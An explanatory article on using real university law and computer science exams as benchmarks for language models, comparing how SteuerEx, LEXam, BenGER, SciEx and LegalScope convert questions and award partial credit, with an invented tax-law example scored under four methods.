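# Testing Language Models on Real University Examinations: Validity, Point Weights and Partial Credit

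## What exam-based benchmarks are and why they were proposed

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many computer systems to compare their results. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain material that researchers wrote or collected for the benchmark. An exam-based benchmark uses examinations that teachers or licensing bodies set for human candidates, who sat them and received grades. Its builders usually also use the examiner's solution and point scheme, and mark a model's answer roughly as an examiner would mark a student's.

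Several of these benchmarks based on law exams have appeared since 2025. A sound legal argument can earn points even when it is incomplete or differs from the examiner's solution, so legal exams are hard to score with any method that accepts only one right answer. Computer science exams include calculations and database queries, which more often have a definite correct result, but they also require proofs and explanations.

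### Short answers and long ones

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have mostly built test sets that a computer can score unaided. The answers in these standard NLP datasets are short. A model may have to return a label, such as "fair" or "unfair" for a contract clause, the letter of a multiple-choice option, or, in exact-match scoring, a word or number identical to the stored one. *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (Clark and Etzioni, 2016) reproduces a school problem that suits exact-match scoring. A pie company's staff used 816 eggs in the morning and 1,339 over the whole day, so how many did they use in the afternoon? Only 523 earns any credit. The model's score on the dataset is its accuracy, the share of items it got right. Random guessing among four options yields about 25 percent.

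*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks from 36 sources, on matters such as hearsay, privacy policies and merger agreements. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenGER* that most of these tasks are short-form.

A short answer does not show the reasoning behind it. Guha and colleagues explain legal reasoning with an invented company, BusinessMart, which sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A court must determine its "principal place of business". A lawyer first identifies that issue, then recalls the rule from the Supreme Court case *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct its activities. The lawyer then applies the rule to the facts (the chief executive and the board work in California) and concludes that the answer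 is California. In a standard dataset the correct output could be that one word, and a model that guessed the state with the headquarters would score as well as one that knew the case. An examiner could spread the points over all four steps, so that a student who stated the rule correctly but misread where the board works would lose only some of them.

A written university exam of this type has four parts: a set of facts, a free-form answer, a reference solution and a rubric. In law, the free-form answer may run to several pages. The examiner writes the reference solution, which is a model answer, and the rubric, which sets out what earns points and how many. The point weight of a question, or of a part of the solution, is the maximum number of points it can add to the total. Partial credit is some but not all of the available points, given for an incomplete or partly correct answer.

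Rubrics vary in how finely they divide a solution. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built the SteuerEx benchmark from German tax law exams and split every reference solution into statements of law, fact or calculation, each graded separately and worth between 0.5 and 13 points. Other graders follow the structure of the argument. German law students learn to write case solutions in the *Gutachtenstil*, or opinion style, which Nagl and colleagues break into four steps: name the legal norm to examine, interpret its elements, fit the facts of the case to each element, and finally state the result. Graders read the whole solution because fluent prose can hide a missing step, most easily the one that applies the law to the facts.

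### Who grades, and what the grade means

A computer cannot mark a free-text answer by comparing two strings. For decades researchers in machine translation and summarization have relied on measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text. These measures fail in law. *LEXAM* (2025), which describes a benchmark of Swiss law exams, explains that high overlap does not show that the legal reasoning is correct, and that correct reasoning may overlap very little with the model answer. For example, "the claim has lapsed" and "the claim has not lapsed" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

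That leaves human graders or an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. The judge typically receives the question, the answer and the reference solution, often with a rubric, and returns a score. It can mark thousands of answers overnight. To check how well it marks, researchers usually have people grade a sample of the answers and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores.

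Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The most common version, Pearson's, runs from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when every increase in one set goes with a proportional increase in the other, and it is near 0 when the two have no linear relation. Suppose a lecturer gives three answers 4, 6 and 9 points, and a judge gives them 2, 4 and 7. The correlation is 1, although the judge gives two points fewer each time and might fail a student whom the lecturer would pass. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, use only the order of the scores. A high correlation is therefore better evidence for a ranking of models than for any single grade.

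Validity is how well the evidence supports what a score is taken to mean. A written test of traffic rules does not show that the candidate can park, even if each question has one correct answer and the grading contains no errors. Validity is a property of an interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. For example, the same exam result may be good evidence that one model knows more German tax law than another, but poor evidence that either could advise a client.

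### From school science to the bar exam

Exams entered artificial intelligence research as an alternative to the Turing test. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Critics found that a poor substitute. Clark and Etzioni trace proposals to use standardized tests back to at least 2003.

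Project Halo, an early trial sponsored by the company Vulcan in the early 2000s, had several features of today's exam-based benchmarks. Three teams built systems that used knowledge coded into formal rules to answer questions on a chemistry syllabus. The exam had 169 questions that the teams had not seen, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*. Fifty were multiple-choice and the rest were open. To earn full points, a system had to give the correct answer and explain it in clear, succinct English. Three chemists graded the papers independently, and nobody tried to coordinate their standards.

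In 2016, Clark and Etzioni proposed using school exams in science and mathematics as one part of a larger battery of tests for machine intelligence. They wanted a measure that was easy to understand, ranged from simple to hard questions and resisted shortcuts, and they thought these exams came close. They argued that systems should take the exams exactly as written, so that nobody could tailor the wording to a program. One of their examples, from a New York State science exam for nine- and ten-year-olds, asks which surface is best for a roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. Answering it reliably requires some knowledge of skating, and programs that relied on which words tend to occur together did badly because "sand" often appears near "surface" and "grass" near "race".

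Clark and Etzioni also addressed an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that exam writers, who write for people, leave out what every person knows, which a machine may not know. For example, school exams don't include the question of whether you can still see the moon after you shut your eyes. Clark and Etzioni replied that many ordinary questions depend on such knowledge indirectly. Their reply covers the examples they chose, but exams still sample what people find hard to learn, which need not be what machines find hard.

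*From F to A on the New York Regents Science Exams*, a later article by the same group (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues), reported that their program Aristo had reached the top grade, but only on multiple-choice questions in eighth-grade science. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, applied the multiple-choice format to a much wider range of subjects, including law and history, and became a standard benchmark for language models.

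Public attention turned to professional exams in 2023, when OpenAI announced that its GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam, with a percentile rank that later research disputed. In the same year, Guha and colleagues complained that evaluations of legal reasoning relied heavily on certification exams, which do not always represent what lawyers would use a language model for. Reliance on these exams continued, and in November 2026 *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) described public legal exams as the "default proxy" for legal reasoning ability.

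### The case for using real exams

Proponents of using university exams as benchmarks point out that subject experts wrote the questions to decide whether students had learned enough to pass, and had their own reasons to make the questions clear and the grading workable. Clark and Etzioni had already argued that a collection of exam questions is a natural sample, whereas researchers who invent questions to test common sense risk testing their own preconceptions of it. Subject experts can sometimes grade the models' answers too. In *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), computer science lecturers, who had in most cases written the exam questions, marked the answers of seven language models as they would mark students' work, without knowing which model had produced which answer.

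Another argument for exams concerns the form of the answer. Dinh and colleagues object to multiple-choice tests partly because they exclude whole classes of task. Writing a proof cannot be turned into a choice between options, and for some questions any list of options gives the answer away. People also seldom give a language model four answers to choose from when they use it. In law, the objection is more about diagnosing failures. *LEXAM* argues that if a benchmark records only the final output, nobody can tell whether a model missed the issue, misremembered the statute or misapplied a rule that it had stated correctly.

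Wind and colleagues emphasize degrees of correctness most. In a tax exam, an answer can cite the right provision and classify the income properly but compute the wrong amount. Short-answer and right-or-wrong scoring gives that answer zero, the same as an entirely wrong one, while an examiner would give it perhaps most of the points. Partial credit should therefore separate models that a stricter method would score the same. It should also show where each model loses points, provided that graders apply the rubric consistently.

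Exams also come with a student baseline, the results of human candidates on the same or similar papers, though this advantage is less common than the others. Dinh and colleagues obtained student averages for 117 of their 154 questions, and Wind and colleagues had anonymized results for each area of tax law. *LEXAM* reports no human results, because of institutional restrictions. Nagl and colleagues collected their own baseline of 220 human solutions to 15 cases, written under a two-hour limit. Of these, 65 were written without the help of a language model and 155 with it.

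Some proponents add that exams are harder than other benchmarks. The best model that Dinh and colleagues tested in 2024, Claude 3 Opus, earned 59.4 percent of the points on their computer science exams, while the highest MMLU accuracy they could cite was 88.8 percent. They acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap is also weak evidence that exams are realistic, since a low score can come from demanding questions, strict grading or a rubric that rewards details that don't matter in practice. The figures also date quickly, since Claude 3 Opus is from early 2024.

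*LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark for Portuguese law, uses multiple-choice and similar formats instead of long answers, on the ground that long explanations are harder to assess accurately. This concern is serious because a multiple-choice score has no grading error once the answer key is right, while every argument for free-form exams depends on a person or model being able to grade them well enough to preserve the extra information they provide.

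### Five benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how exam-based benchmarks work in practice comes from five of them. They differ in their source material and, just as much, in the smallest unit a grader scores.

| Benchmark | Presented by | Material | Size | Unit of scoring | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteuerEx | Wind and colleagues | 18 tax law exams from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg | 115 questions, 752 scorable statements, 1,035.5 points | Single statement, worth 0.5 to 13 points | February 2026 |
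| LEXam | Fan and colleagues | 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, 2016 to 2023 | 7,537 questions: 2,841 open, 4,696 multiple-choice | Whole answer for open questions; chosen option for multiple-choice | 2026 (conference version) |
| BenGER | Nagl and colleagues | 581 German cases from a law journal and 15 new ones | 596 case tasks, plus 531 short questions on legal principles | For cases, ten dimensions of the answer, with the total converted to the German scale of 0 to 18 | 2026 |
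| SciEx | Dinh and colleagues | 10 computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2022 to 2024 | 154 questions | Whole question, up to the lecturer's maximum | 2024 |
| LegalScope | Han and colleagues | Bar and similar legal exams from four countries; 56 Chinese court judgments | 861 exam items and 276 case prompts | Whole answer from 0 to 4 for exams; three dimensions from 0 to 4 for cases | November 2026 |

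SteuerEx divides points most finely, splitting an average question's nine points among six or seven statements. SciEx, the only one of the five benchmarks outside law, lets the lecturer decide how to divide a question's points. It includes 33 questions that involve images.

LEXam exists in versions of different sizes. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, reports 7,537 questions, while *LEXAM* reports 4,886, a figure that still appears in the abstract on the conference's *LEXam* poster page. Both versions use the same 340 exams and 2,841 open questions, but the number of multiple-choice questions grew from 2,045 to 4,696. This number could grow without adding exams because the builders created the multiple-choice questions by taking single statements from 761 original multiple-choice and true/false questions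 and recombining them in groups of two to five. For some questions, they also varied the number of options.

BenGER and LegalScope only partly fit the definition of an exam-based benchmark. BenGER takes 581 cases from a journal for law students, ranging from early undergraduate exercises to material for the German state examinations, which candidates sit to enter the legal profession. Legal experts on the research team wrote the other 15 cases for the benchmark, so no university has used them to pass or fail students. Most of the exam items in LegalScope come from exams for admission to legal practice rather than from university courses. The United States accounts for 603 of the exam items, China for 94, the United Kingdom for 86 and Australia for 78. Some items keep their answer options and also ask for a short explanation.

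The second half of LegalScope uses court cases instead of an exam. Han and colleagues took 138 disputed issues from the Chinese judgments and turned each into two prompts. In one, the model must defend the court's treatment of the issue, and in the other it must attack that treatment. The same 28 models, with the same settings, answered both halves, but no exam question is paired with a case on the same point of law.

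### The claim

Wind and colleagues call SteuerEx "a more faithful measure of model generalization to real-world legal reasoning". The general claim is that exam-based benchmarks measure ability more realistically than standard NLP datasets do. But Wind and colleagues warn that scores on their text-only questions do not comprehensively measure competence in tax advice.

A benchmark can be realistic in two senses, and the arguments for exams support them unequally. It may reproduce how universities examine, with authentic questions, long answers and the examiner's own points. Its scores may also show how a model would do at the work the exam prepares people for. The first kind of realism leads to the second only if the points reflect the quality of the answer, whoever or whatever assigns them, and mean roughly the same for a model as for a student. Han and colleagues test part of this by comparing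 exam scores with scores on real cases, and they find a strong but imperfect correlation.

Standard datasets can also be realistic in the second sense. Guha and colleagues asked lawyers to contribute tasks that either test an interesting legal skill or would be useful in practice. A law firm that wants a model to sort contract clauses may learn more from a set of labelled clauses than from a graded essay on corporate tax.

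## How exams are turned into test questions

Preparing an exam for a language model takes several steps, and each removes something that was available to the students or required of them. Some of this is lost before anyone edits a question.

### Obtaining and choosing exams

Benchmark builders need permission to use and publish exam papers. For SciEx, Dinh and colleagues met and emailed with the lecturers until all of them agreed to a public release. They also asked the lecturers for reference solutions and difficulty ratings, but 34 of the 154 questions lack a reference solution. The LEXam team downloaded its exams from the University of Zurich's public website, where model developers could also have found them. The dean of the law school approved their use and publication, according to *LEXAM*. Wind and colleagues had permission to use the Erlangen tax exams for research, and one of them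 works at the chair that set the exams.

None of these three benchmarks includes students' answers. A reference solution reveals much less than a marked script about where an examiner was generous or strict.

The choice of exams narrows the material further. SteuerEx contains only exams from 2016 onward, most of them from 2020 or later, because German tax law changes often. All the exams come from one university chair, and Wind and colleagues warn that exam design and grading emphasis vary between universities. Two subjects, corporate tax and the fundamentals of tax law, account for 100 of the 115 questions.

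LEXam is much broader, covering 116 courses that include church law, legal sociology, tax law and banking law. A Zurich student takes each exam after a course on that subject, but a model's overall LEXam score is an average over all the exams, so no student has a comparable grade.

### Figures, tables and forms

Many exams contain material that a text-only model cannot read. Wind and colleagues left out exams that relied mainly on tables, calendars, graphics or forms. If an exam had only a few of these elements, they rewrote the elements in Markdown, a plain-text format that can separate table columns with vertical bars. They acknowledge that forms and calculation templates are central to real tax work.

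One of the gaps is in the corporate tax exam of summer 2023. A student earned 62 points on it, but SteuerEx contains only 46 of its points, so at least 16 points' worth of the exam is missing.

Dinh and colleagues kept questions that included images. Four of the seven models they tested could not process images, so these received only the question text. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V received the images with captions, so that the text could refer to them. Llava, a small open model, could take only one image at a time, so the researchers joined multiple images into one, with blank space between them.

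Some tasks required students to draw on a figure. The models could produce only text, so Dinh and colleagues asked them to describe what they would draw. The lecturers found that some descriptions worked, but occasionally a model gave the path of an image file that did not exist. Describing a diagram is also a different task from drawing one, because a description can be vague about the exact placement of lines that a drawing requires.

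Keeping the image questions preserves more of the exam but makes some scores harder to interpret. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 earned 32.8 percent on SciEx, a score that includes questions whose images it never received. Dinh and colleagues also compared the models on text-only questions in English, where grades were generally higher and more models beat the student average. This comparison excluded German questions as well as those with images, so it does not show how much the missing images alone lowered the scores.

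### Splitting questions without losing the facts

An exam question often opens with a long set of facts, followed by several parts that ask about them. Wind and colleagues made each part a separate item and kept the full facts and legal context with it. Suppose a question describes a baker who sells a delivery van, then asks whether the profit is taxable and how large it is. Nobody can answer the second part without the purchase price, which may appear only in the opening paragraph.

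Later parts can also change the facts, for example by asking the student to assume that the baker had leased the van. *LegalBench.PT* solves this by putting the opening facts before every question, followed by all the assumptions the exam had introduced up to that point.

This keeps the information but changes how the examinee works. A student can reuse an earlier result, go back and correct it when a later part reveals a mistake, and decide how much time to spend on each part, but a model that receives one item at a time cannot. Dinh and colleagues also gave their models one question at a time.

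The questions vary greatly in size. In SteuerEx, the summer 2022 corporate tax exam became 14 questions worth 52.5 points in total, while the winter 2020/21 income tax exam is a single question worth 66 points.

Extraction can also separate a question from material it needs. Three legal experts graded a sample of 50 LEXam answers, and the team replaced one of the questions because it might not have been fully self-contained. One doubtful question in 50 is too little evidence to estimate how common this problem is, but where it occurs, a model loses points for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of law. The prompt that accompanies each LEXam question instructs the model to point out when the question refers to a case whose text is missing.

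### The conditions under which models answer

In SteuerEx, a model receives only the text of the exam question. The prompt contains no statutes, worked examples or instruction to reason step by step, and no passages retrieved from a document collection.

Wind and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for all 17 models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature controls how random each choice is. At 0 the model always outputs the most probable token, so a second run should give the same answer. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but each score is based on one answer per question and does not show how much a model's answers would vary under its usual settings.

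They also capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words in English and fewer in German, so that no model could gain points just by writing more. The cap was the same for a two-point question on corporate reorganizations and the 66-point income tax exam.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate thoughts before they answer, and in rare cases one used all the tokens the cap allowed before reaching an answer. Wind and colleagues therefore raised the cap to 32,768 tokens for the full DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, but not for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a smaller reasoning model derived from it. The full model scored 39 percent on SteuerEx and the smaller one 20 percent. The different caps make this comparison uneven, though they may explain little of the gap because such failures were rare.

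Wind and colleagues deleted the reasoning before grading and kept only the final answer. Reasoning traces often contain several contradictory ideas, and a grader looking for a point of law might find it in one that the model later rejected. This matches ordinary exams, where students choose what to submit.

LEXam's prompt gives models more help. It names the course, tells the model to assume Swiss law unless the question indicates otherwise, and asks for citations down to the paragraph and number. It also tells the model to state that "no pertinent information is available" if it finds no relevant considerations. The full DeepSeek-R1 answered LEXam questions at a temperature of 0.6, with 8,192 tokens for reasoning and answer together, a quarter of its allowance in SteuerEx. Its scores on the two benchmarks were therefore obtained with different prompts and token limits as well as different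 exams.

The larger difference is between models and students. German students usually take tax exams with the law in front of them. Universität Rostock's *Zugelassene Gesetzestexte zu steuerlichen Klausurteilen* (2026) tells candidates to bring bound editions of at least eight statutes, including the income tax, corporate tax and VAT acts, but forbids commentaries and administrative guidelines. At Marburg, Müller-Franken's *Zugelassene Hilfsmittel für die Klausur „Steuerrecht I“* (2019) allowed collections of tax, public and civil law without commentary. Universität Potsdam's *Erlaubte Hilfsmittel in den Klausuren zur betriebswirtschaftlichen Steuerlehre* is more permissive, allowing the tax guidelines and a simple calculator as well as the statutes.

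Indirect evidence suggests that students could take statute books into the Erlangen exams. The website of the chair that set the exams (FAU, *Studium & Lehre*) refers students to rules on permitted annotations in statutes, which would make little sense if the books were not allowed.

SteuerEx gives points for precise citations, so access to the statute can affect scores. A student who remembers that Germany taxes some private sales of land within ten years of purchase can look up the provision, Section 23 of the Income Tax Act. A model without the statute has to recall the section number, and it earns only part of the points if it applies the right rule but leaves out a required citation. Requiring citations therefore tests a model's memory of provisions that students only have to find and use.

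Wind and colleagues chose these conditions to isolate what a model has learned, and they accept that the results may overstate the limitations of systems that can search the law. Models also have advantages over students. Dinh and colleagues note that their models had no time limit and tended to write long answers, some even when the question asked for a brief one. A longer answer is more likely to contain something that earns points. A model probably scores lower without statutes and higher without a time limit, but neither group measured how much by running the same questions under both conditions.

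### From statements to answer options

Some benchmark builders also change the answer format. LEXam keeps its open questions open-ended but rebuilds the closed ones as multiple-choice questions, using individual statements from the original exams. Each new question presents two to five statements and asks which are correct. The four answer options are combinations, such as "statements 1 and 4". One is correct, and a program picks the three wrong ones at random from all the other combinations.

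No student has sat the resulting multiple-choice questions in this form, and the same statement can appear in several of them. A model that misjudges one statement may therefore get several questions wrong, so the number of questions overstates how much independent evidence there is. In the earlier version of the dataset, 544 of the 1,660 main multiple-choice questions came from a single course, the 2019 introduction to Swiss law.

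LEXam tested how much the number of options matters, using 385 questions with five statements each. It offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 options and kept the text and order of the statements the same. Each statement can be true or false, so 32 options cover every possible combination (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

All seven models did much worse with more options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, fell from 68.6 percent with four options to 35.6 percent with 32. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, fell from 58.6 to 16.0 percent and dropped from third place to last.

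*LEXAM* attributes this sensitivity to "spurious signals and guessing behavior", but much of it may instead arise because the model has to judge all five statements correctly to get a question right. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 81 percent of the time, and that its errors are independent of one another. When all 32 combinations are offered as options, a single error leads it to a wrong option. It would therefore get only about 35 percent of the questions right (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35).

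With four options, the same model can still answer correctly after misjudging one statement, because the combination that matches its five judgments is usually not on the list. Suppose it picks the option that differs least from its judgments and breaks ties at random. The correct option differs in only one place, while a randomly chosen wrong option usually differs in more, so after one error the model still picks the correct option about 73 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives its expected overall accuracy.

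| Options offered | Accuracy of pure guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), measured | Model that judges 81% of statements correctly, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 68.6% | 71% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 51.6% | 56% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 45.2% | 43% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 35.6% | 35% |

The calculated figures closely match Gemini's results, although the hypothetical model's knowledge never changes. The match is rougher for other models. When the same calculation starts from their results with 32 options, it predicts four-option scores of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 59 percent for GPT-4o, but they scored 58.6 and 53.7 percent.

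The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, since statements about the same facts often depend on the same rule. If errors tend to occur together, the model answers more questions without any error, so it could score 35 percent with fewer than 81 percent of its judgments correct. Still, the calculation shows that a large drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model was guessing. The hypothetical model would score 81 percent if an examiner gave one point per statement, but between 35 and 71 percent on the multiple-choice versions. A written exam with partial credit avoids this particular distortion.

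### Rewriting long questions as short ones

*LegalBench.PT* describes a more drastic conversion. Its builders collected 341 exams with solutions from the law faculty of the University of Lisbon, most of which asked students to analyze a case and defend a position. They first tried to keep the long-answer format and have GPT-4o grade its own answers against the examiners' solutions. This failed because the solutions were very detailed and had no clear rules for penalizing mistakes.

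The builders then had GPT-4o write multiple-choice, true/false and matching questions from the exam questions and their solutions. Some solutions were too long for GPT-4o to cover in one output, so the builders ran each exam question through it twice, including the new questions from the first round in the second. This produced 10,951 questions. The builders removed duplicates and every question that cited a law or article by number, partly because laws change and many questions gave no date. This left 4,723 questions. GPT-4o tended to make the second option correct, so the builders shuffled the options.

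A model can lose points on SteuerEx for omitting an article number, but no question in LegalBench.PT depends on one.

A practicing lawyer on the team checked 33 of the new questions and found that the answer key was wrong for four, or 12 percent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 28 percent. If it is 12 percent, more than 500 questions have a wrong answer key, and a perfect lawyer would score about 88 percent. In an overlapping sample of 64 questions, 12 tested mainly reading comprehension. The builders tried to use GPT-4o to filter out such questions, but this failed.

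GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it might have had an advantage on questions it had written. To check, the builders had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate a second set of questions for a few areas of law and tested both models on both sets. They found no significant bias toward either model.

The Lisbon exams mainly tested whether students could notice the legal issues in a case and build an argument about them. Even a perfect conversion to multiple choice would lose this, because each question names the issue and supplies the possible conclusions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, notes that language models now write answers that pass law exams and concludes that legal AI needs benchmarks that grade open text.

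## How partly correct answers earn points

To score partly correct answers, benchmark builders have to choose what the grader marks (a single point of law, a quality such as clarity, or the answer as a whole) and how many points to deduct for an omission or a mistake. Depending on these choices, the same answer can earn nothing or more than half the points.

### One statement at a time

Wind and colleagues use the most detailed procedure, checking each SteuerEx answer against the reference solution one statement at a time. A statement may classify a transaction, cite a provision, describe a procedural step or give an intermediate figure. The maximum score for each statement follows the original exam's point scheme.

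The judge is the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each statement, it receives a new prompt containing the exam question, the full reference solution, the model's answer, the statement to grade and its maximum points. It returns the points awarded and a one-sentence justification in a fixed, machine-readable format. Grading one model on all 115 questions therefore takes 752 judgments, and grading all 17 models takes almost 12,800.

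The judge must compare legal meaning and ignore differences in wording. It gives full credit if the answer states the substance correctly and no credit if the substance is missing or wrong. It gives partial credit if the answer is partly right, and Wind and colleagues give the examples of a correct classification without the required citation and a correct citation with incomplete reasoning. The judge needs each statement's maximum points because half of a ten-point statement should earn more than half of a one-point statement.

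This rule does not set the deduction for a missing citation. On a two-point statement, the judge could reasonably deduct half a point or one and a half. The grading prompt may be more specific, but Wind and colleagues are withholding it while they run an online grading service, to keep the benchmark from leaking into training data.

The rest is addition. If statement number *i* has the maximum mᵢ, the judge awards a number of points aᵢ that satisfies

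0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ mᵢ

A question with *n* statements then has the score A and the maximum M:

A = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

M = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

The benchmark score adds up all 115 questions and expresses the sum as a percentage of the available points. With the questions numbered from 1 to 115, it is

Score = 100 × (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₁₁₅) / (M₁ + M₂ + … + M₁₁₅)

The denominator is always 1,035.5. The full DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, reached its 39 percent with 399 points.

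Wind and colleagues also trained their own model, SteuerLLM, on German tax law, and it scored 28 percent. Small general-purpose models earned almost no points on most questions, while SteuerLLM often earned a middling share and only occasionally a high one. The researchers conclude that their training mainly made partly correct answers more likely. Most of this improvement would not have shown up in the results if only complete answers had earned points.

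### Larger units

In the other four benchmarks, the grader judges more at once. In LEXam, each open answer receives a single score, which is the lowest of the scores given by three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3). Using the lowest score limits the effect of one judge grading too generously, for example when the answer comes from its own model family.

Two members of the LEXam team with doctoral-level legal training wrote the grading prompt and revised it in a pilot study. According to *LEXAM*, a key difficulty was deciding how severe the penalties should be. The final prompt instructs the judge to check whether an answer follows the structure of the professor's solution and to penalize invented or incorrect citations. A judge that grades the whole answer can also detect contradictions between passages that would each pass on their own, but the score does not show which step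 of the argument failed.

BenGER divides 100 points among ten dimensions of the answer, such as the correctness of the result, the application of the law to the facts, and terminology. The prompt describes what high, middling and low marks mean for each dimension. For the application of the law, an answer earns 13 to 15 points if it uses the facts consistently, about 8 to 11 if it is abstract in places but still resolves the essential points, and fewer if it gives definitions with hardly any application. Unlike a list of statements, this method can account for an answer that spends three pages on a side issue and two lines on the main one. It is worse at locating a particular gap, because a low mark for legal knowledge may mean that one important rule is missing or that several are slightly wrong, and a reader could learn which only from the judge's written justification.

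Three of the ten dimensions concern form. Together they are worth ten points, and they barely separate strong models from weak ones. Nagl and colleagues report each model's score with and without these points, so the number each model earned for form can be calculated. On the 15 cases written for the benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (2026) earned about 8.5 of the ten points and Meta's Llama 4 (2025) about 7.7, although their total scores were 69.3 and 37.8.

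LegalScope grades exam answers on a five-level scale. Han and colleagues define the levels as follows:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Covers the decisive legal points and reaches a compatible conclusion |
| 3 | Correct core direction, but some elements are missing |
| 2 | Relevant legal content, incompletely applied |
| 1 | Only generic or weakly related legal statements |
| 0 | Wrong, irrelevant or impossible to evaluate |

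Multiplying by 25 turns these levels into scores from 0 to 100. The scale works for almost any question and does not require dividing up the reference solution. However, answers that lack one minor element and answers that lack three can both receive a 3. Averaging over 861 questions may still reveal small differences between models, but the score for a single answer is very coarse.

SciEx uses the lecturers' own marks as its scores. A lecturer who wrote the question knows what it should test and can decide how many points to deduct for a mistake that no rubric covers. But each question's score is again a single total, and two lecturers may reach the same total for different reasons.

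### One incomplete answer under four methods

The question, answer and marks in this example are invented. A woman bought a flat for 200,000 euros in 2018, rented it out the whole time and sold it for 260,000 euros in 2024. Selling it cost her 5,000 euros. Over the years she had deducted 20,000 euros of depreciation from her rental income. Is her profit taxable under German income tax law, and how large is it? The question is worth ten points.

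According to the reference solution, Section 23 of the Income Tax Act taxes private sales of property within ten years of purchase. The exception for homes in which the owner has lived does not apply to a landlord. The seller must subtract the depreciation from the purchase price, which leaves 180,000 euros, so her profit is 260,000 − 180,000 − 5,000 = 75,000 euros.

A model answers that the profit is taxable as a private sale because fewer than ten years passed between purchase and sale. It calculates the profit as 260,000 − 200,000 − 5,000 = 55,000 euros. It cites no provision and does not mention the exception or the depreciation.

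A grader who marks each statement separately, and gives nothing for a wrong figure, might award these points:

| Statement in the reference solution | Maximum | Awarded | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profit is taxable as a private sale under Section 23 | 2 | 1 | Correct classification, no citation |
| Fewer than ten years passed between purchase and sale | 2 | 2 | Correct |
| The exception for owner-occupied homes does not apply | 2 | 0 | Missing |
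| Depreciation reduces the purchase price to 180,000 euros | 2 | 0 | Missing |
| The profit is 75,000 euros | 2 | 0 | Wrong amount |
| **Total** | **10** | **3** | |

The next table uses BenGER's ten dimensions and their real weights. The marks are again invented, but they follow the descriptions in the judge's prompt.

| Dimension | Maximum | Awarded | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the result | 20 | 12 | Taxable is right, the amount is wrong |
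| Legal knowledge | 15 | 8 | Knows the ten-year rule but not the depreciation rule |
| Application to the facts | 15 | 8 | Uses the dates, ignores the letting |
| Identification of the issues | 10 | 4 | Two important issues missing |
| Choice of legal basis | 10 | 6 | Right rule, no provision |
| Depth on the main problems | 10 | 5 | Too little on the calculation |
| Method | 10 | 6 | Steps recognizable but incomplete |
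| Organization | 5 | 4 | Easy to follow |
| Terminology | 3 | 2 | Understandable, slightly imprecise |
| Formal correctness | 2 | 1 | No citation |
| **Total** | **100** | **56** | |

On LegalScope's scale, the answer probably deserves a 2, or 50 out of 100, because it contains relevant law but applies it incompletely. A more lenient grader could argue that the core direction is correct and give it a 3, which would add 25 points. A right-or-wrong method that checks the amount would give the answer no points, because 55,000 does not match 75,000.

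| Method | Points out of ten |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong, by the amount | 0 |
| Five statements | 3 |
| One overall score from 0 to 4 | 5 |
| Ten dimensions | 5.6 |

The dimensions give a higher score here because they reward qualities that no statement covers, with seven of the 56 points for form and six for method. The missing depreciation lowers several of the dimension marks a little, but in the list of statements it removes all credit for two entries. Other weights could change the order of the scores, so the example shows only that the methods can give one answer very different scores. The pass mark in BenGER is 50 points, so a candidate would pass with 56 points but fail with 30 percent.

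A right-or-wrong score also depends on what the question asks. If the question had asked only whether the profit is taxable, the same reasoning would have earned all ten points. BenGER gives a rough idea of how often a model gets the decision wrong but the reasoning right, or the reverse. Its 531 short questions require a yes or no and a brief explanation, and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, marks the two separately. In May 2026, twelve models gave 6,365 answers, of which 1,541 contained the wrong decision. In 222 of these, about one in seven, the judge still found that the model had applied the law soundly to the facts, but right-or-wrong scoring gives them no points. It gives full points to another 175 answers that had the right decision but applied the law weakly.

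### One mistake, charged several times

In the invented example, the final amount of 55,000 euros is wrong only because the model forgot the depreciation. It calculated correctly from its starting figure of 200,000 euros, so the amount is a consequential error, a wrong result that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. The strict grader deducted two points for the depreciation and two more for the amount. An examiner who does not penalize the same mistake twice would restore the last two points, raising the total from three to five.

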